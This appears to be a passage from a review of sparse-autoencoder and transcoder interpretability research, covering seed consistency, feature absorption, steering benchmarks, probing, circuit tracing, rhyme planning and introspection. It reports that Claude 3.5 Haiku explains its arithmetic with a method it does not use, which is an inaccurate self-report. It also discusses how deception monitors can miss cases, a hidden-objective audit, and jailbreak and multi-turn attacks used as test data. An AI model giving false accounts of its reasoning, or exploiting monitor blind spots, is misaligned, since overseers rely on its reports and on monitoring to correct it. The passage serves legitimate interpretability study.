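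The looser figures may overstate the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched ReLU latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With tens of thousands of latents, this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random values. One of those two pairs has an average cosine similarity below 0.2, and it may have matched more because of the shared starting values than because of anything the autoencoders learned. The same problem affects comparisons within Gemma Scope, whose autoencoders all started from the same seed, as the Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose.

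Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge if the runs share an objective and a distribution of activations, and training approaches the best possible solution. That solution must also be unique, apart from the order of the latents. More data makes the samples more representative, but it can't make the best solution unique and may not be enough for training to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many different solutions at which training can settle. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

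### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every seed gave the same result, the features found would still depend on how many latents researchers chose, as Bricken and colleagues saw early on. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In their 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents covered the same text. One responded most to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

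Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tested whether a larger dictionary is just a more detailed version of a smaller one, as it would be if splitting were the only difference. They ran the tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, uses "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

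The first method, called stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction should improve. If the smaller dictionary already covers that information, adding the latent counts it twice and makes the reconstruction worse, so the researchers have to remove the overlapping latents. In GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Going from 768 latents to 1,536, the researchers found 657 without a close counterpart. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

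The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones had a different problem, because some of their latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so only one has to be active. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

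To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" represents each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's components, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

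The evidence that latents are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that they are divisible. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Related features may also have similar directions without being built from each other, so an overlap between "Einstein" and "scientist" doesn't prove that the model represents Einstein as a sum of parts. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

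### The latent that skips "short"

The capital E in the Einstein example suggests another way latents can mislead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter, which is a useful test because the correct answer is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the latents most similar to each probe in the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

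In layer 3, the researchers found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". A separate latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction has only a small component along the "starts with S" probe, but it activates about five times as strongly as the general latent would, so it adds a similar amount of "S" to the model's activations. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the right first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the "S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the "short" latent had absorbed part of the general latent's function.

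Training encourages this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1, so that its activations for the word "short" are s + t. If each direction has its own latent, both latents have an activation of 1, and the penalty is proportional to 2. If the "short" latent instead points along (s + t)/√2, it can reproduce the activations by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. As long as the "starts with S" latent stays off, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower.

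Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only clear cases, where the general latent is completely off and one other latent dominates.

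Absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to warn of a problem. A latent for deception might look reliable on sampled text but stay off for a particular kind of deception that has its own latent. Comparing decoder directions might not reveal this failure, because in the artificial example the general latent's decoder direction was still correct and only the inputs that activated it had changed. Two dictionaries could therefore have matching "starts with S" latents that miss different words.

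But absorption probably isn't the main reason that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption increases with longer training, and so does the overlap between seeds.

### What disagreement implies

Latents found in only one run may still be real, because two incomplete samples of real features would also differ. Suppose a model had about 78,000 equally discoverable features and each dictionary of 32,768 latents captured a random selection. Two dictionaries would then share 42% of their latents, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, even though every latent represented a real feature.

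Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the latents in each were missing from the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much easier to find again than others. Either a long tail of rare features or a large group of arbitrary latents would produce this pattern.

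Separately trained dictionaries can differ even when the data has a known set of true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents on it. The average cosine similarity between the true features and their matches was 0.95, but the average between two runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents gave each run several ways to represent the same feature. With 800 features and only 80 latents, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Dictionaries can therefore be inconsistent both when they are too large and when they are too small, though for different reasons.

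Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that different runs may describe the same region of activation space with different directions. Similarly, one person might describe places on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far northeast and northwest. Both descriptions are accurate, though they share no directions. In a region with many dimensions, the closest matches between runs could have cosine similarities well below 0.7.

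The researchers tested the idea with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run occupied much the same region as those from another. However, that region had about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, so the overlap is a fairly weak constraint. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

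The unstable latents also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Explanations of unstable latents mostly described fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Differences between runs therefore weaken claims about individual latents more than claims about the whole dictionary.

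Agreement between runs is also more informative than a good explanation score. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds, but explanations of the latents could still score highly. Agreement isn't a perfect test, since Nanda's two runs on a one-layer model both produced a cluster of rare latents along the same direction, which nobody could interpret.

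Checking whether dictionaries agree requires at least one more training run, but Lim and colleagues could predict which latents would recur from six statistics of a single dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be the most reproducible.

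## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, each with a probability. When the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out later that month, he judged that it had fulfilled three of them. His probabilities implied 3.74, so the paper scored −0.74 by his scoring rule. The shortfall was small, but he cared a lot about one of the failed predictions, that Anthropic would show latents could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could.

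Casper called the experiments brilliant but said the examples were cherry-picked. He wanted researchers to choose a set of edits in advance, make them with latents, and compare the results with fine-tuning and other established methods. He had also begun to worry that the research did more for Anthropic's image than for safety.

Some people who replied thought Casper was undervaluing the result. They argued that it was important to know whether the method would work on a large model, and that outsiders could run some of the missing comparisons but not that experiment. One person asked whether steering wasn't already a practical task, since latents learned without labels might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. Casper answered that Anthropic hadn't shown its steering to be competitive. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because an autoencoder takes so much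 computing before anyone can make the first edit.

The investment firm a16z claimed in a policy memo that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. He partly blamed Anthropic's publicity for the memo, but others thought the fault lay with a16z, since Anthropic's paper discussed its own limitations.

Researchers have since run many of the comparisons Casper asked for.

### Steering a model towards refusal

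In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) compared steering a model with a sparse autoencoder to giving it a simple written instruction. O'Brien works at EleutherAI and his nine co-authors work at Microsoft. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests without further training.

To find a suitable latent without relying on labels, the researchers asked Phi-3 how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidates to a high value and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals on 250 other prompts. Alternatives included a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, telling the model to consider safety, and attention steering, which makes the model attend more closely to that instruction.

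| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Successful multi-turn attacks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6% | 56% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 29% | 68% | 84% |
| Attention steering | 92% | 56% | 68% | 56% | 69% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 91% | 41% | 43% | 59% | 70% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96% | 68% | 33% | 36% | 36% |

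The latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts far more than the system prompt did, but it also raised refusals of safe ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 percentage points without any intervention, 51 with the system prompt, 50 with the latent at 10, and 28 with the latent at 12. By this rough measure, steering made Phi-3 refuse more in general without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B did better. Its refusals rose from 60% to 80% on unsafe prompts and only from 3% to 12% on safe ones, but its maths score fell from 79% to 61%.

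The average for multi-turn attacks, in which a user works towards a harmful request over several messages, also overstates how well the latent compares with the system prompt. The attacks covered five topics, one of which was Molotov cocktails, and the researchers had found the latent in a refusal to explain Molotov cocktails. On that topic, 97% of attacks succeeded with the system prompt and 45% with the latent at 12. On the other four topics, attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average with the system prompt and 29% with the latent.

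The lost accuracy on knowledge and maths is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark questions that the steered model refused to answer. It got more of them wrong, and on the multiple-choice test it strongly preferred answer C. Steering with a latent for philosophy could do even more damage, and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes from steering in general, as Anthropic's own tests on Claude also suggest. O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious, which would spare most ordinary users. Their autoencoder was fairly small, with 24,576 latents, and a larger one might contain a more specific latent for refusal.

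### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Testing one refusal latent can't show how well steering works in general. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested it much more broadly, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. All but one of the researchers work at Stanford, and four had taken part in the audit of OpenAI's neuron explanations.

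For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and the researchers paired them with 72 ordinary answers from Gemma. The simplest method they tested, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other:

w = (average of h over texts with the concept) − (average of h over texts without it)

Here h is the model's activation vector for a token. The dot product h · w measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to h steers the model towards it. The calculation needs labelled examples but no training.

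A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any of the three grades is 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on another five.

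The table averages the results over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1 is the team's own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
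| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The latents' average steering score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of their answers got a zero for concept, instruction or fluency, because any answer without a zero scores at least 1. By the same reasoning, between 11% and 55% of the answers from prompting failed in this way. Difference-in-means also failed on most answers, and it beat the latents on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

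Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but steered worse than sparse autoencoder latents. This agrees with the few comparisons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper, where probes mostly failed to steer. Anthropic was apparently right about probes, but it hadn't tried subtracting one average activation from another.

The detection results reflect the quality of the labels as much as that of the latents. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using labelled examples instead of its Neuronpedia label, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one labelled for that concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' bad results.

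A classifier that used only word counts, not Gemma's activations, scored 0.914, so the concepts were easy to detect from the text. GPT-4o mini wrote all the training examples with the concept, and Gemma wrote all those without it. The supervised methods could therefore have learned partly to distinguish the two models' writing, an advantage that a latent with an existing label didn't have. The test set limits this problem by including texts in which GPT-4o mini uses a related word in a different sense.

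### Choosing better latents

Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering, and the steering score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*. They give each latent two scores based on the tokens its direction promotes most. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered. Latents with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

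In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark combined output scores with better labels and called the result a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they tested whether the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent could predict the tag. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B.

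On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting overall, but nearly matched it on the concept grade alone. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, and got results as poor as those in AxBench. The improvement therefore probably came from changing the latents and labels rather than from some other difference in the set-up. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which surprised them because the rest of their method depends only on when a latent is active.

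The comparison with LoRA isn't like for like. AxBench sampled its concepts from a list of labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 pairs where a latent fitted a tag best. They also favoured common topics, which may be easier to steer towards. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, and LoRA might have too, but they didn't test it on them. They present tuning the steering strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that AxBench also tuned it for each concept.

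Their result is still good evidence that AxBench underestimated what the best latents can do. But finding those latents took labelled data, and autoencoders were supposed to have the advantage of not needing labels. Other work on selecting latents also starts from a known target. For example, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking latents by statistical scores alone is suboptimal, and suggests adding latents that split the same concept between them.

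Jørgensen and Hansen see steering mainly as a way for researchers to check a latent's label. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for commercial products. They note that prompting has the advantage because developers train models to follow instructions.

### Classifying text when data is scarce or faulty

Prompting can't replace every use of a model's activations. A monitor for deception, for example, may need to detect something that prompting wouldn't reveal. The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, and researchers hoped sparse autoencoder latents would help when labelled data was limited or unreliable. If a few latents already represent the right concept, a classifier that uses only those has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

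Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 datasets, including tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. Three of the five researchers work at MIT, and the other two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, work at Google DeepMind. For each dataset, the team trained a logistic regression on the best 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents, a method called sparse probing. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

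With 113 datasets and several autoencoders, latents were bound to beat other methods sometimes by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether a practitioner who always picks the method that does best on validation data would get better results on new data if latents were among the options. Under normal conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would choose latents for 14 of the 113 datasets and get slightly worse results on average than without that option.

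They then made the task harder in four ways:

- With scarce data, the classifiers had as few as two training examples.
- With imbalanced data, one class made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- With noisy data, up to half of the training labels were randomly flipped.
- With shifted data, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

Access to latents didn't improve the average result at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Validation examples would have been misleading for noisy and shifted data, so the researchers compared latents directly with logistic regression in those cases. Latents did worse on average. The researchers got similar results when they ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

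A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. For one of the shifted datasets, the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase at all, and its AUROC fell to 0.64. Anthropic's best-known latents for Claude 3 Sonnet work across languages, but users can't tell from a latent's label whether it will do the same.

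Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that classifiers using latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting dangerous biology questions. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain this. Anthropic took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and did the same for each dimension of the raw activations. This makes sense for latents, but a single dimension of the raw activations usually has no particular meaning, so its maximum tells a classifier little. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to look at:

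score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder latents with baselines on 60 datasets. When they used only the last token of each prompt, latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. With Anthropic's method of taking the highest activation, the share rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they included a better baseline. Anthropic used a single dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't obtain, so it may be one of the few where latents are better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but that promising results had repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

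Better autoencoders might eventually match simpler methods, but progress on the usual measures doesn't guarantee it. SAEBench compares autoencoders with one another, so a new design can rank higher without beating a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones did slightly better at classification, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

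### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a large stake in sparse autoencoders. It had released Gemma Scope, and in an earlier progress update its researchers said the team's two main goals were to apply autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, a task the team cared about.

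The team trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 prompts. Some hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The final test used new sources of prompts, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks. They expected classifiers that used a few latents to generalize better to these prompts than a linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activations.

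The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single latent couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on similar prompts, but they did noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when the team trained them on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

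Smith and colleagues say this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They were also influenced by AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and a failed attempt to use latents to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The few clear successes, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code, seemed niche to them. They still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations, but no longer thought they would be "a game-changer for interpretability".

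These findings are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies. AxBench and both probing studies also relied mainly on the Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a flaw in those would affect all three. However, the DeepMind researchers had more reason than most to hope for a positive result.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with DeepMind's conclusion from its probing experiment. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a classifier cope with new kinds of prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability as a whole. In reply, the DeepMind side accepted that researchers could choose better tasks, but held that the size of the gap still counted against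 autoencoders. If linear probes can detect harmful intent and the autoencoder's latents can't, either harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or the autoencoder failed to find it.

Another commenter in the discussion thought the comparison was unfair for a different reason. With clean labelled data, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool because it is trained to detect exactly the concept that people defined. The model may represent harm slightly differently, and a latent that captured the model's representation would score worse on the human labels. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

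Latents may be more useful for noticing things that nobody thought to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues saw that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones. The harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, so a classifier could have done well by learning punctuation. They corrected this before the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from this use of latents.

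Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with sparse autoencoders, but found that simpler methods could match them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for full stops led them to notice that the ChatGPT samples more often ended with one. They also found this flaw by running a logistic regression over ordinary text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

They also found a latent for ungrammatical sentences that disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On the sentences judged mislabelled, the latent was much more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the rest.

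The same question arises about Anthropic's most practical demonstration, a 2025 auditing exercise in which autoencoders helped teams find a hidden objective in a language model. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well for this task. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. However, this search requires the training data, which companies seldom publish.

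Marks sees more promise in cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. His team worked on one such case, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. They reduced this reliance by switching off latents that seemed related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still believes that few other methods could handle harder versions of it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing data.

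Some of the interest has since moved to transcoders, which take the input to a layer and learn to predict its output:

transcoder error = ‖m(x) − ŷ‖²

Here m(x) is what the layer computes from x, and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of it. A transcoder's latents therefore describe steps in a computation, which makes it easier to trace how one leads to another. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would be a major advance either, because transcoders share many of the autoencoder's weaknesses. Another participant in the discussion with Marks liked Anthropic's work on transcoders as a source of hypotheses about a model's behaviour, partly because it no longer depended on finding the model's "true" features. But he wasn't sure that transcoders produce better hypotheses than methods that use only the model's output text, which don't require access to its weights or expensive training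 beforehand.

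## Outside tests of circuit tracing and introspection results

Anthropic based its next set of claims on transcoders. From March 2025, its researchers moved from studying which concepts a model represents to studying how it combines them, and later to whether it can notice and report its own internal state. Outsiders have begun to repeat these experiments on open models, but far less than they have repeated those on sparse autoencoders.

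### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw a graph of the steps that lead a model to its next token:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, where the sum runs over all layers k up to ℓ, a_k lists the latent activations at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds their decoder directions for layer ℓ.
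2. Put these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs, and leave the attention layers as they are. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the predictions missed as error terms, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. This is the local replacement model.
4. Calculate how much each latent contributes to each later one. The contribution of latent s to latent t is its activation times the weight connecting them, a_s × w_{s→t}. These contributions are the arrows of the attribution graph.
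5. Prune the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Group related latents by hand, label the groups, and change their activations in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original model. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. The local replacement model always gives exactly the original output, but only because the error terms supply whatever is missing, so this match isn't evidence that the graph is correct. The graph doesn't explain the error terms. It shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why.

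### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In the introductory example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It might have memorised the answer or might first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers think a shortcut operates alongside this two-step route.

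They then tested the graph on Haiku. When they turned down the Dallas latents, Haiku named other state capitals, and when they turned down the latents for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland in place of the Texas ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Like the Stanford team's interchange interventions, the swap is a specific test, so it is good evidence for an intermediate step, but only for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are success cases. That fraction is their own judgement of how often they learned something, not an accuracy rate.

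Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by switching off latents and measuring the effect on later ones. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore probably more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

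In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Because Anthropic co-wrote the review, it isn't an outside assessment. Its more lasting contribution may be the open transcoders and software that came with it, which let others draw graphs for models they can inspect.

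### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders have focused most on the claim that Haiku plans ahead when it writes verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

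Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed the end of the line and some of the words leading up to it. Injecting a latent for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with an injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether Haiku had no plan in the other poems or the transcoder had missed it.

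The claim that models plan ahead has two parts. In forward planning, something the model represents early determines the word it later writes. In backward planning, the model also chooses the words in between so that they lead naturally to the planned word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests for both in Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Ameisen also co-wrote Anthropic's papers, so this is only partly an outside test.

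The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme, or 80% if matching vowels counted. Hanna and Ameisen looked for latents representing the rhyme at the end of the first line and replaced them with latents for a different rhyme. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme of the second line as predicted. Steering also changed some intermediate words, but their further tests suggested the models lacked strong backward planning.

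A less impressive explanation also fits the forward result. A model could remember that it needs a word ending in "-ight" without having chosen one, and pick "night" or "light" only at the end of the line. Changing the remembered sound would still change the rhyme. Anthropic's evidence is stronger on this point because its researchers injected particular words, including words that didn't rhyme with the first line.

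*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes instead of transcoders. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then trained probes on open models' activations to predict the word that completes the rhyme. With ordinary text, predictions got steadily better toward the end of the line, as expected if models only improvised. With couplets, probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did much better than probes within the second line. The signal at the line break appeared only in larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

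Results from two methods therefore indicate that information relevant to the rhyme is present early and becomes clearer with scale. But a probe can score well on rhyme accuracy from the sound of the first line's last word alone, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Steering provides some of the missing evidence. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) changed models' rhymes with contrastive steering vectors. Calculating these vectors doesn't require a transcoder, so the effect doesn't depend on Anthropic's tool.

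It is less clear that the plan is at the line break, where Anthropic found it. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin also found that steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B worked only at a particular position, but that position wasn't the line break. The same paper estimates that the open models it covers are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and that their transcoders have between a tenth and a two-thousandth as many latents as Haiku's. A different result in such a small model is weak evidence against the claim about Haiku, but it does suggest that the line break isn't the key position in every model that rhymes.

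### Asking a model whether it notices an injected thought

A model may also be unable to describe steps that its graph shows. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum while separately working out the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. The model probably learned this explanation from text about arithmetic rather than by observing its own calculation.

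In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect and identify concepts injected into their activations. In his experiments, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he first finds a concept vector, a direction in the activations that represents a concept, and adds a multiple of it at one layer, as in ordinary steering. He also asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

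Lindsey injected 50 random concepts at different layers and strengths, and another Claude model judged the answers. A successful answer had to say that there was an injected thought, name it correctly and be coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written an out-of-place word could infer from its own text that something is odd.

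Outsiders have found the effect in open models too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits Vogel with reproducing it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2025. Godet found that a model did better than chance on a detection task that didn't need a yes-or-no answer, which addresses the objection that steering might just make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) made it harder for a model to succeed by reading its own steered output. Its researchers steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking the model about it. The model could still use the stored activations from the first turn, but its answer was no longer being steered as it wrote. The researchers also examined answer probabilities, which can show a weak effect that sampled text would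 miss. They found signs of introspection in this model and in two larger ones. In all three, the signal weakened in the final layers, so a model may contain more information about the steering than its answer shows.

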